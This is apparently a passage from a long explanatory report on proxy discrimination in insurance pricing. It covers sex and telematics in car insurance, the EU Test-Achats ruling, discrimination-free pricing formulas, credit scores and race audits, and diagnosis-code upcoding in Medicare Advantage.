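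The weekly measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Doubling a week's distance raised expected claims by only 9% in this study, while doubling a year's distance raised them by about 52% in the 2018 study. One week's distance is a noisy proxy for how much a person usually drives, so sex may still help predict the part it misses. The sample could also explain some of the disagreement, since it contained only 922 at-fault claims and was collected about seven years later.

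All these drivers had accepted a recording device, and most were young. Boucher and Pigeon report that only 10% to 15% of their insurer's customers chose telematics, and that bad drivers seeking a discount were over-represented. The European studies also modelled the number of claims, not their cost. There is therefore good evidence that distance explains much of the sex gap in young drivers' accident rates, but the evidence is weaker for older drivers and for the size of claims.

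### The Test-Achats judgment

In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. It required insurers to stop using sex to set premiums and benefits in new contracts, but let member states exempt insurance for which accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to Insurance Times' *Why insurers believe gender must continue to be a factor*, leading British insurers lobbied to keep pricing by sex, and the Treasury agreed with them.

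Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumers' association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid. On 1 March 2011, in case C-236/09, the Court ruled that it was invalid. The directive aimed at equal treatment and treated men and women as being in comparable situations. The Court found that an exemption a country could keep indefinitely worked against that aim and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to change their prices.

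The Court did not say the insurers' statistics were wrong. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised it, had dealt more directly with sex as a proxy. She argued that habits, work and other circumstances affect people's risks, and that insurers used sex instead because it was easy to record. In her view, convenience could not justify this, just as it could not justify pricing by race.

Insurers replied that a price based on expected cost applies the same standard to everyone. If women cost less to insure, a common price makes them pay part of men's costs. An insurer that cannot observe distance driven has no obvious variable to use in place of sex. Ayuso and her co-authors note in their companion paper that replacements are especially hard to find in life insurance.

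The telematics evidence supports Kokott's view that sex was largely a substitute for something else, at least among young drivers. But it also confirms that sex helped predict risk, so insurers without telematics would lose useful information if they couldn't use it.

The European Commission published guidelines on the judgment in December 2011. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) explains that insurers may still use a true risk factor that correlates with sex, but not a feature that correlates with sex and has no effect on claims. The Commission gave the example of engine size. Insurers may charge more for powerful cars even if men drive more of them, but they may not price car insurance by the driver's height or weight.

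### Prices after the ban

Men and women still paid different amounts on average after the change. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* cites figures from Confused.com, a price comparison site, which put the average gap in Britain at £27 immediately afterwards. Such a gap can be legal, since men may drive more powerful cars or cover longer distances.

Some insurers turned to telematics. One new British brand, "drive like a girl", accepted both sexes and required a device that recorded their driving. Insurethebox, another telematics insurer, told Insurance Times that it did not use sex in pricing. Even so, women who renewed after their first year in 2019 got an average discount of 28%, and men got 25%. If the scores behind these discounts measure driving well, an insurer that prices by how people drive should expect such a difference.

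Insurers may have replaced sex with another proxy, occupation. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, tested this in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"* (2015). He compared premiums before and after the ban to see whether British insurers had begun to price occupations by their share of men. His results for young drivers suggested that they had, as premiums for male-dominated occupations rose relative to those for other occupations.

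Occupation can become a proxy for sex even if the insurer doesn't intend to evade the law. When an insurer deletes sex from its data and estimates its prices again, the estimated effect of occupation includes the part of sex's effect that occupation can predict. The new prices fit the claims better than prices that ignore occupation, so an analyst who looks only at accuracy would see nothing wrong.

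### A price without proxy discrimination

An insurer discriminates directly when it uses a protected trait, such as sex, to set a price. Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment that arises because permitted inputs carry information about a protected trait. A price difference between men and women does not by itself establish proxy discrimination. If men pay more because they drive farther, and distance itself causes claims, the insurer is charging for distance.

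Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, credit a 2022 paper by Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich with the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination. That paper, *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, starts from the expected cost μ(x, d) of a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected trait d. An insurer that simply drops the trait charges

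price with the trait dropped = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the values of d, and P(d | x) is the share of customers with trait d among those with characteristics x. The proxy discrimination comes from P(d | x), because the insurer is in effect using x to guess d. Lindholm and his co-authors replace this share with a fixed weight P*(d) that is the same for everyone:

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) · P*(d).

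A natural choice for the weight is the trait's share of the whole portfolio.

Suppose that each man costs an insurer £600 a year and each woman £400, and that half the customers are men. Half the customers work in occupation A, which is 80% men, and the rest in occupation B, which is 20% men. Occupation itself has no effect on cost. If the insurer stops using sex to set prices but still uses occupation, it charges 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = £560 in A and 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 400 = £440 in B. If it instead averages the costs for men and women with fixed weights of one half in both occupations, everybody pays £500.

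| | Man in A | Woman in A | Man in B | Woman in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected cost | £600 | £400 | £600 | £400 |
| Price with sex dropped | £560 | £560 | £440 | £440 |
| Discrimination-free price | £500 | £500 | £500 | £500 |

When the insurer stops using sex, men pay £536 on average and women £464, so 36% of the original £200 gap remains. A woman in occupation A does worst. She costs the insurer £400 but pays £560, because it in effect treats her as a man. If everyone paid the same price, she would still pay more than she costs, but no more than other drivers.

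The formula still lets prices differ by occupation if occupation really affects costs. Suppose work in occupation A raises costs by half for both sexes, to £900 for men and £600 for women. Dropping sex now gives prices of £840 for A and £440 for B, so A pays 91% more. The discrimination-free prices are £750 and £500, which keep only the true 50% difference. This is close to the approach in the Commission's guidelines.

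But it leaves the insurer short, with an average cost of £640 and an average price of only £625, because the occupation with the higher costs also has more men than the fixed weights assume. Raising both prices by 2.4%, to £768 and £512, closes the gap and keeps the ratio between the two prices.

The formula also depends on which characteristics are in the data. If people in occupation A have longer commutes and the insurer doesn't record distance, the effect of commuting will appear in the model as an effect of occupation. Fixed weights remove the guess about sex, but the remaining factors may still not be what causes claims.

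### Measuring what remains

Regulators may also want to know how much proxy discrimination an existing rating plan contains. Miao and Pesenti describe recent work by Lindholm and others that measures it through the variation in prices. In the first example above, all the variation between £560 and £440 comes from guessing sex, whereas in the second, part of the difference comes from occupation itself.

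Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, instead measure how much the mix of protected groups differs between price classes. In the first example, one class is 80% men and the other 20%, which is a large difference. The measure shows how much a price class reveals about a customer's sex, whether or not the insurer has a good reason for the classes. Even a plan based only on distance would score above zero if men drove farther than women.

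Miao and Pesenti propose a different standard, which lets the insurer use the protected trait to model losses but requires that small changes in the trait's distribution not affect the price. They also hold expected losses fixed for people with given permitted characteristics, to avoid subsidies between customers. In the example, that second condition would keep the expected loss in occupation A at £560, the figure that Lindholm and his co-authors want to remove from the price.

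Denuit and colleagues judge fairness by value for money. They call a price fair if men and women who pay the same premium also cost the insurer the same on average. A common price of £500 fails this test if the men who pay it cost £600 on average and the women £400. Charging men £600 and women £400 passes. They point out that a price that meets this standard generally has to depend on the trait in question, here sex. The standard therefore conflicts with a ban on using the trait, and they propose it for traits that insurers may legally use. Because the same price can pass one test of fairness and fail another, no single measure can settle whether it is fair.

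### Cost, adverse selection and the need for data

Making prices less sensitive to sex usually makes them less accurate. In the first example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference between price and expected cost) is £80 when the insurer stops using sex and £100 when everyone pays the same. Hansen and colleagues prove more generally that, beyond a certain point, making price classes more alike in their mix of protected groups forces premiums away from individual risk.

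Supporters of equal treatment can accept this cost, since the rule is meant to stop insurers from basing prices on sex even when sex is informative. In this example, though, each woman pays £100 more than she costs the insurer. Better measurement reduces the conflict between equal treatment and accurate pricing. If sex predicts nothing once the insurer knows distance and driving style, μ(x, d) is the same for both sexes, and the best price, the price with sex dropped and the discrimination-free price are equal. Most of the telematics studies suggest that car insurance can come close to this for young drivers, though the newer Spanish sample suggests that some difference may remain.

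Adverse selection is a more practical worry. It occurs when a price attracts customers who cost the insurer more than they pay. Suppose one insurer charges everyone £500 while a rival charges £560 in occupation A and £440 in B. Customers in B move to the rival. The first insurer keeps those in A, who cost £560 each, and loses £60 on every policy. An insurer may therefore go out of business if it is the only one to adopt the discrimination-free price.

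A rule that binds every insurer prevents this undercutting. Low-cost customers could still give up insurance, but drivers can't easily do so because the law requires them to insure against damage to others. Insurers can still try to influence who applies, however. Denuit and colleagues explain that European insurers generally keep sex in their internal cost estimates, partly to guard against adverse selection. An insurer that charges £500 therefore knows that it gains £100 on each woman and loses £100 on each man, which gives it a reason to aim its advertising at women.

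Lindholm's formula also requires data on the protected trait, because nobody can estimate separate costs for men and women without knowing each driver's sex. The insurer needs this data only to estimate the model. Once it has a price for each occupation, it can quote without asking a new customer's sex. Customers who don't want the insurer to know their sex may still find the requirement perverse. But deleting the trait from all records would make things worse, because nobody could tell whether occupation affects claims or merely predicts sex.

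Insurers usually have data on drivers' sex but often lack data on race, and Boucher and Pigeon had none on race for their study. The lack of data also makes it harder to test whether credit scores stand in for race.

### Marital status in California

California had already barred insurers from using sex to price car insurance when it proposed, in September 2026, to end insurance pricing by marital status. United Policyholders' *Gender can no longer be used to calculate auto insurance rates* cites a Consumer Federation of America count of six other states that banned pricing car insurance by sex, although Michigan's ban covered only part of its market.

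Marriage is an odd proxy for driving risk because it need not change how anyone drives, though it may go with age, shorter trips or a more cautious temperament. If an insurer classes drivers only as married or single, a careful driver whose spouse dies could pay a higher premium for the same driving. Marital status can also carry information about race, because marriage rates differ between racial groups. Boucher and Pigeon attribute some of these differences to historical barriers.

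In Boucher and Pigeon's study, the most relevant evidence here, marital status had a weak effect on the number and size of claims, and telematics reduced or removed it. If the same holds in California, insurers that measure driving would lose little accuracy by giving up marital status. But the data came from Canadian customers who had chosen telematics, and Boucher and Pigeon warn that other insurers may get different results. An insurer without telematics would lose more accuracy, though probably not much if the effect of marital status is as weak as it was in Canada.

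A ban could also repeat what McDonald found with occupation. In Boucher and Pigeon's data, marital status correlates with age and credit score, so a model without it can recover some of its effect from other factors. California could check for this only if insurers kept recording marital status after they stopped pricing by it. The state could then compare the prices they charge with prices that use fixed weights for married and single drivers.

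## Credit history as a stand-in for insurance risk

Credit history is a harder case than marital status. It predicts claims well, nobody has established why, and it differs a great deal between racial groups. In most American states, people with poor credit pay more to insure their cars and homes.

Insurers summarise a credit report in a credit-based insurance score. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a guide from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, explains that a lending score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, while an insurance score predicts whether that person will file a claim. Both draw on late payments, debts, the age of accounts and applications for new credit, but may weight these items differently. To build an insurance score, developers take policies whose claims they already know, look up each customer's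 credit report from before the claims, and search for the items in it that best predict those claims.

FICO, the company behind the best-known lending score, introduced an insurance score for homes in 1993 and one for cars in 1995. It estimates that 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers now use such scores where states allow it. Most states forbid insurers to refuse cover or raise a price because of the score alone. California and Massachusetts go further and keep credit out of both car and home pricing, while Hawaii bars it for cars and Maryland for homes.

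### What the score predicts

In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study these scores. The resulting report, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), used data from five car insurers with 27% of the market, covering policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC's economists sorted customers into ten equal groups by score and compared what the insurers had paid out for each group.

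Customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers nearly twice as much as those in the highest tenth under property damage liability cover, which pays for damage to other people's cars and belongings. After the economists allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Low-scoring customers had more claims, but their claims were about the same size as other people's, except under comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire and hail. Their comprehensive claims were also larger, possibly because their cars were stolen more often.

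Because the insurers had supplied the data, the FTC also checked an independent industry database of claims, which showed a similar pattern for the same year. Over the following six months, the link between scores and collision claims (damage to the customer's own car) grew much weaker, so a score may predict claims less well as it ages.

An insurer can learn little about one driver from even a predictive score. Drivers with the lowest tenth of scores made 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, more than double the rate of those with the highest tenth, but most of the low scorers made no claims. The FTC estimated that if insurers added the score to their other rating factors, predicted costs would fall for 59% of customers, typically by 13%, and rise for 41%, typically by 16%.

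### Home insurance and the Washington ban

The best evidence on what people pay comes from home insurance. In *Pricing Protection* (2026), Blonz, Hossain and colleagues linked 70 million policies to the owners' mortgages, their credit scores when they took out the loan, and a model of each property's disaster risk. In 2024 the fifth of owners with the lowest credit scores, about 670 or less, paid about $550 a year more than the fifth with the highest scores for the same cover and deductible (the part of a loss the owner bears). The difference was about 24% of the average premium.

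Allowing for disaster risk did not reduce the premium gap between credit groups, which suggests that the gap does not arise because people with poor credit live in more dangerous places. From 2015 to 2024, moving from the best credit group to the worst raised the premium by about $354. That is close to the increase of about $360 from moving from the fifth of homes least exposed to disasters such as hurricanes, hail and wildfire to the fifth most exposed.

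Credit pricing may not explain all of this gap. People with good credit may also shop around more, or get a discount for buying car and home insurance together. A short-lived ban on credit pricing in Washington State allowed Blonz and colleagues to separate its effect from these other causes. The insurance commissioner issued the ban as an emergency rule in March 2021. It took effect that June, and a court overturned it in October. The commissioner tried again in 2022, but that rule never took effect, and a court ended that attempt in August.

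The researchers followed the same mortgages through successive renewals, so anything that stayed fixed, such as the condition of the house, could not affect the comparison. Before the ban, premiums in the credit groups moved in parallel. After it, annual premiums fell by about $175 for owners in the lowest credit fifth and rose by about $100 for those in the highest, relative to the middle fifth. The ban removed about 70% of the premium gap between owners with high and low credit, but the gap was back to its old size by September 2022. The researchers saw little change in how much cover people bought and no effect on missed mortgage payments.

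People with poor credit therefore gained at the expense of people with good credit, as expected when insurers spread the same total cost differently. The experiment shows that credit pricing itself causes most of the gap, but the policy data contain no claims, so we can't tell whether the gap matched a difference in claim costs.

### What happens when insurers merely drop credit

Washington let insurers comply by giving every customer the same "neutral" credit factor and leaving the rest of the rating plan unchanged. If an insurer instead re-estimates its whole plan without credit, the other factors will absorb part of credit's effect, as occupation seems to have absorbed part of the effect of sex in Britain.

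Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, estimated the size of this effect from about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They treated credit as the trait to protect, since it is closely related to income and race, and split drivers into low-score and high-score groups. They then calculated two prices for each driver, one that leaves out credit and a discrimination-free price that averages over the credit groups with fixed weights.

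Most drivers would pay slightly less if insurers dropped credit than if they charged the discrimination-free price. But a minority would pay 15% to 30% more, because their permitted characteristics resemble those of people with low scores. Driving experience, the most useful of the 16 permitted variables, is strongly correlated with credit. One 19-year-old man in the data had a high score, but his other characteristics suggested a low one, so dropping credit moved his price well away from the best estimate of his cost. He is in the same position as the woman in a mostly male occupation who pays a man's premium.

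The problem is smaller on average. The distance between the two groups' price distributions was about $117 when the model used credit, $63 when it dropped credit and $50 under the discrimination-free price. Dropping credit thus achieved most of the reduction that the discrimination-free price would have, but the remaining error fell heavily on a few people.

### Why credit might predict claims

One popular explanation for the link between credit history and insurance claims is that people who pay bills on time may also be more careful in other ways, such as braking early and cleaning the gutters. Another is money pressure, since a worried driver may be less attentive and a poor one may put off repairs. A third is willingness to claim, since owners without savings have to file for small losses that other owners may pay for themselves to keep a clean record. Low-scoring drivers might also drive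 farther, perhaps because more people share each car. Distance explained much of the sex gap among young drivers, but the FTC did not test whether it explains the link with credit.

The FTC tested whether neglected maintenance explains the link between credit scores and insurance risk. If it were the main reason, the score should matter much less for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. The lowest-scoring tenth cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth among the oldest cars, 1.64 times among middle-aged cars and 1.68 times among the newest. Maintenance may therefore explain a little of the link, but not most of it.

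For homes, Blonz and colleagues break the expected cost of a claim into three parts:

expected claim = chance of damage × size of damage × chance that the owner files.

Disaster risk, which covers much of the first two parts, did not explain the credit gap. Upkeep did not explain it either, since the gap persisted among homes less than 15 years old. The researchers also considered dubious claims, which insurers would be more likely to fight in court, but the credit gap was no larger in states where insurers spent more on legal costs.

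The remaining possible explanation is that owners with poor credit are more likely to file claims. Postcodes with lower average credit had more frequent claims, though smaller ones. Insurers also charged owners with poor credit more for the same disaster risk. In 2024, each extra dollar of predicted disaster loss added about $1.10 to the premium of an owner in the lowest fifth of credit scores and $0.90 for one in the highest. This difference fits the idea that people short of cash file more readily, but it accounts for only about 19% of the credit gap. The researchers call their tests suggestive.

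Willingness to claim is a weaker explanation for cars, because the person seeking money in a property damage liability claim is usually the other driver. A customer with savings might still settle privately, but that is unlikely to explain a ratio as large as 1.7. Insurers point to driving itself. According to United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors* (2024), their trade association has published telematics data linking low scores to hard braking and acceleration. If the link is sound, it favours carefulness or stress over filing habits as the explanation. It also suggests that insurers could base prices on braking instead of credit scores.

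### The case for pricing by credit

Insurers argue that they may use the score to set prices because prices should follow expected cost and the score predicts cost.

The evidence for the second premise is good. For car insurance, it comes from the FTC's work and several earlier studies. There is less evidence for home insurance, but the Texas insurance department found in 2004 and 2005 that customers with higher scores cost insurers less relative to their premiums. Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007) quotes an industry group that called credit information one of the best predictors of loss.

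For the defence to hold, however, poor credit must predict higher costs and the surcharge must be about the right size. The FTC measured costs when insurers set most premiums without scores, and Blonz and colleagues measured premiums without seeing individual claims. Neither study can show whether people with poor credit cost enough extra to justify a 24% gap.

Consumer groups have criticised the lack of an explanation for why credit history predicts claims. Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that if insurers need not show a connection between a characteristic and losses, they could price by hair colour. This fails as an objection to the score's accuracy, because hair colour would first have to predict claims after allowing for age, driving record and other factors, as credit does. Actuarial standards do not also require an explanation of why a characteristic predicts claims.

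The objection is stronger when it concerns the future, because nobody can tell when a proxy will stop working without knowing why it works. Washington's commissioner argued that the pandemic and the mortgage relief that came with it had made credit histories unreliable. An unexplained proxy can also reward the wrong behaviour. A driver charged by the mile can save money by driving less, but one charged by credit can save by paying down a card, which may do nothing for road safety. Blonz and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that a homeowner who pays for a risk-reducing improvement may damage their credit score and could end up with a higher premium on a safer house.

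The fairness objection applies to the first premise. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) called it unfair to charge drivers with spotless records more because of their credit. Consumer Federation of America (2023) added that every state except New Hampshire requires drivers to buy car insurance, so they cannot simply refuse the price. A low credit score may also reflect an illness, a lost job or a mistake in the credit report.

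Insurers reply that without the score, low-risk customers would have to subsidise high-risk ones. A clean record is also weaker evidence of low risk than it sounds. Drivers in the lowest tenth of credit scores average 12 collision claims per 100 cars a year. If claims happened at random and everyone in that group had the average rate, about 70% of them would go three years without a claim. In the highest tenth, which averages fewer than 6 claims per 100 cars, at least 83% would. Most people in both groups would have clean records, so the record alone can't separate them.

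This rebuts the objection that credit history adds nothing to a driving record. Other critics think people should pay only for risks they can control, or that compulsory insurance should spread the cost of bad luck. They reject the first premise, so more claims data won't change their minds.

### Adding race to the model

A reader who accepts both premises could still object that the score works by identifying race. In the FTC's data, the typical African American customer scored higher than only 23% of all customers, and the typical Hispanic customer higher than 32%. Adding the score to the other rating factors raised predicted costs by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered them by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

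The score might nevertheless predict claims equally well among people of the same race, and the coefficient-shift test checks whether it does. An analyst estimates the effect of the score on cost twice, first without race in the model (b₁) and then with it (b₂). In a simple linear model with two racial groups,

b₁ − b₂ = g × d,

where g is the difference in average cost between the groups among people with the same score and other characteristics, and d is how much the share of one group changes with each point of score. If either is zero, the effect of the score does not shift, and the score is not standing in for race. If the whole effect disappears when race enters the model, the score was doing nothing else.

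The FTC ran this test with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table shows how much more the lowest-scoring tenth cost than the highest-scoring tenth.

| Type of cover | Cost ratio without race and income | Cost ratio with race and income |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For property damage liability, the effect of the score did not shrink at all, as the formula predicts, because African American and white customers had similar costs for that cover. The effect changed most for comprehensive cover, but the FTC warned against relying on that result. The FTC's measure of local risk was based on accidents and captured theft poorly, so the race variable may have reflected differences in theft between neighbourhoods.

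The FTC then recalculated predicted costs using the smaller effects from the models that included race. The increase due to the score fell from 10% to 8.9% for African Americans and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanics. By this measure, about a tenth of the score's effect on African Americans and a sixth of its effect on Hispanics came from standing in for race. The increase that location caused for African Americans fell similarly, from 5.4% to 4.7%. The score also predicted claims within each racial group, which it could not do if it only identified race.

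The score was only slightly a proxy for race, but most of the higher cost for African Americans remained. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one objects to proxy discrimination or to unequal prices themselves. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted risk equally well with smaller racial differences.

Regulators often have to test an insurer's prices instead of its claims, and this creates a statistical problem. The analyst needs to know whether a shift is larger than chance would produce, and its variance is

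Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂).

Standard practice leaves out the last term, treating the two estimates as independent. But both come from the same list of prices and tend to move together, so the usual formula overstates the uncertainty in the shift. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied both versions to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of them, while the corrected one showed a statistically significant shift at all 34. At 16, the shift was also large enough to matter under the researchers' threshold. They present this as an illustration because their data describe postcodes rather than people.

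### When race is itself a guess

The FTC could obtain customers' race from Social Security records. Insurers usually cannot, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two with Bayes' rule:

chance of race r ∝ (share of people with that surname who are r) × (share of all people of race r who live in that area).

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that an area is home to one in 10,000 white Americans and one in 1,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.00006 for white and 0.0004 for Black, so the method gives someone with that surname in that area an 87% chance of being Black. If the same person lived in a mostly white suburb, the method would probably classify them as white.

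Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to average car premiums for their postcode, age and sex. The method classed 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it classed as Black were white.

Because of these errors, each imputed group contains many people from the other. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums averaging $2.66 a month more than white voters. If each person had paid exactly the average for their true race, this mixing would have reduced the gap between the imputed groups to $1.71.

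But when the researchers used the actual premiums, the imputed gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. The method tends to misclassify people as members of whichever group is most common nearby, so the imputed groups differ more by neighbourhood than the real ones do, and premiums also vary by neighbourhood. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with imputed race. For Asian voters, by contrast, imputed race understated the raw gap.

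Xin and colleagues studied the estimated effect of race, but the same errors should also affect how much the score's coefficient shrinks when imputed race is added. If the mistakes were random, imputed race would account for only part of the effect of true race. The coefficient would then shrink too little, and the test would miss some proxy discrimination. But because the mistakes vary by neighbourhood, imputed race can also pick up local differences in cost unrelated to race, which could make the coefficient shrink too much. An analyst who has only imputed race can't tell which error is larger.

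### Testing rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups. Colorado's draft testing framework under its law SB21-169 compares prices between racial groups after allowing for approved factors such as age and sex. Both this framework and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 contemplate using imputed race.

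According to Huang and Hooker, the two states' proposals contain two tests without naming them. The first, the coefficient shift, checks whether a rating factor stands in for race. The second checks whether people of different races with the same legitimate risk factors pay the same. An insurer can pass one and fail the other. In the Illinois data, all 34 insurers failed the second test. Drivers in minority postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white postcodes of comparable risk.

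Huang and Hooker also want to put the burden of proof on insurers. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5%, and an insurer's data give an estimate of 4% with a margin of error of 6 points. An ordinary significance test finds no gap, because zero lies within the margin, but the true gap could be as high as 10%. Supplying less data would widen the margin and so improve an insurer's chances of passing. Under the rule Huang and Hooker propose, an insurer passes only if its data show that the gap is within the tolerance. The insurer in this example would get a third verdict, "insufficient information", and would have to collect more data.

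But a larger sample would not correct errors in imputed race. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's reported race and run the tests without sharing the data with the insurer. Regulators would then have data similar to what the FTC had in 2007, and insurers still could not use race to set prices.

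## Diagnosis codes as a stand-in for sickness in Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, the insurers that profit from a proxy also supply the data behind it. This differs from the use of credit history in car insurance, where the credit bureau gains nothing from the premium and drivers have little reason to improve their credit just to get a cheaper policy. Medicare is the American federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Ordinary Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. The amount is higher for sicker members, and the government judges how sick they are from diagnosis codes that the insurer sends in.

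Private Medicare Advantage plans covered 34.9 million people in 2025, or 55% of those eligible, and will receive about $615 billion in 2026. These figures come from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

### From a code to a payment

The true variable T is the expected cost of a member's care over the coming year. If the government paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit most by attracting healthy people and deterring sick ones. Michael Geruso, an economist at the University of Texas, says in UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) that adjusting payments for risk "solves a real problem".

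The proxy P is a risk score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates it from facts such as age, sex and disability and from each member's diagnoses. It groups diagnosis codes into categories of illness that cost about the same to treat, and gives each category a weight. Doctors record these codes anyway, so collecting them costs far less than examining 35 million people. A code counts only if it comes from a hospital or a visit to a health professional and the patient's medical record supports it. Codes from one year set the payment for the next:

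payment = base rate × risk score.

Suppose an insurer gets a base rate of $10,000 a year for a member of average risk, who has a score of 1. A 75-year-old woman scores 0.5 for her age and sex and 0.2 for diabetes, so the insurer receives $7,000. Someone at the insurer then rereads her medical chart and finds a mention of narrowed arteries that nobody had put on a bill. Adding that diagnosis raises her score by 0.3, to 1.0, and the yearly payment by $3,000, to $10,000. The woman is as ill as before, and the insurer gets the extra money whether or not anyone treats her arteries.

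MedPAC calculates that in 2022 an insurer would have received $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if he also had a code for vascular disease.

### The same person in two programmes

Private plans could have a higher average score because their members are sicker, rather than because insurers exaggerate. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying whole counties instead of comparing the members of the two programmes. Private plans' share of Medicare members grew faster in some counties than in others. When people move from ordinary Medicare to a private plan, the average sickness within each group may change, but the county's average does not. If both programmes recorded illness in the same way, the county's average score would therefore not depend on how many people had private plans.

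Let s be the private share of members, and d the proportion by which a private plan raises a person's score. Then, roughly,

county average score = average score if everyone had ordinary Medicare × (1 + d·s).

If the private share rises from 20% to 30% and the county's average score rises by 0.7%, then d is about 0.007 ÷ 0.1, or 7%. This estimate would be too high if private plans grew fastest where people were becoming sicker for other reasons. The part of the score based on age and sex offers a check, because recording more codes doesn't change it.

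Geruso and Layton found that the same person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in ordinary Medicare. UT Austin reports that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with medical practices, such as doctor-owned insurers. These insurers have more influence over the people who write the codes. According to MedPAC's summary of the study, scores rose about 6% faster than in ordinary Medicare in the first year after someone joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second.

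Geruso and Layton compared two ways of recording the same illnesses, and either programme could have the less accurate records. These figures therefore don't measure the share of codes that are false.

### What the government overpays

MedPAC now estimates that in 2026 the government will pay private plans $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in ordinary Medicare. Coding adds $22 billion and favourable selection adds $57 billion, while other differences subtract about $3 billion.

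Favourable selection comes from the ordinary noise in the proxy. Two people with the same score can cost very different amounts, for instance because one avoids doctors. People who cost less than their score predicts are more likely to join private plans, perhaps because they mind a restricted choice of doctors less. The government pays the plans the average cost for that score, even though the people who join mostly cost less. A car insurer that overestimated the cost of a class of drivers could correct the price from their claims. CMS doesn't make this correction because it sets its prices from the claims of people who stayed in ordinary Medicare.

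To offset heavier coding, CMS has cut all private plans' scores since 2010. Since 2018 the cut has been about 5.9%, the smallest the law allows. MedPAC projects that coding will raise scores by about 10% in 2026. After the cut, they would still be about 3.5% higher than they would have been in ordinary Medicare (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035).

A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an excess of 20% for 2025. Most of the fall comes from a revised payment formula called V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, report that V28 removes about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS thought insurers could easily exploit. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 coding would have raised scores by about 18% under the old formula and 9% under the new one.

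Supporters of private plans think MedPAC's figure is still too high. In *MedPAC*, a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the remaining effect of coding at only 1.5% to 2%. On payments of $615 billion, that is $9 billion to $12 billion. But Adler and colleagues point out that the analysis applies the new formula to data from 2022, when insurers were still coding for the old one, so it leaves out how insurers have adapted since. MedPAC uses actual scores from 2024, the first year of the new formula, though it does not model how insurers will adapt after that.

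Insurers have to spend part of the excess on extra benefits for members, so an insurer that doesn't add codes finds it hard to compete. In one of MedPAC's examples, two plans cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month each. The plan whose codes produce an average score of 0.97 has $15 a month per member for extra benefits, and the one with a score of 1.03 has $52. A third plan with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating has $49. An insurer can therefore attract more members by adding codes than by giving excellent care.

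### When an added code is true

Defenders of private plans reply that fuller coding can be more accurate. Ordinary Medicare pays for most outpatient care by procedure, so doctors have little reason to list every illness, and many go unrecorded. MedPAC accepts this and names more complete records as one cause of private plans' higher scores. If the woman in the example really has narrowed arteries, a score of 1.0 is more accurate for her than 0.7.

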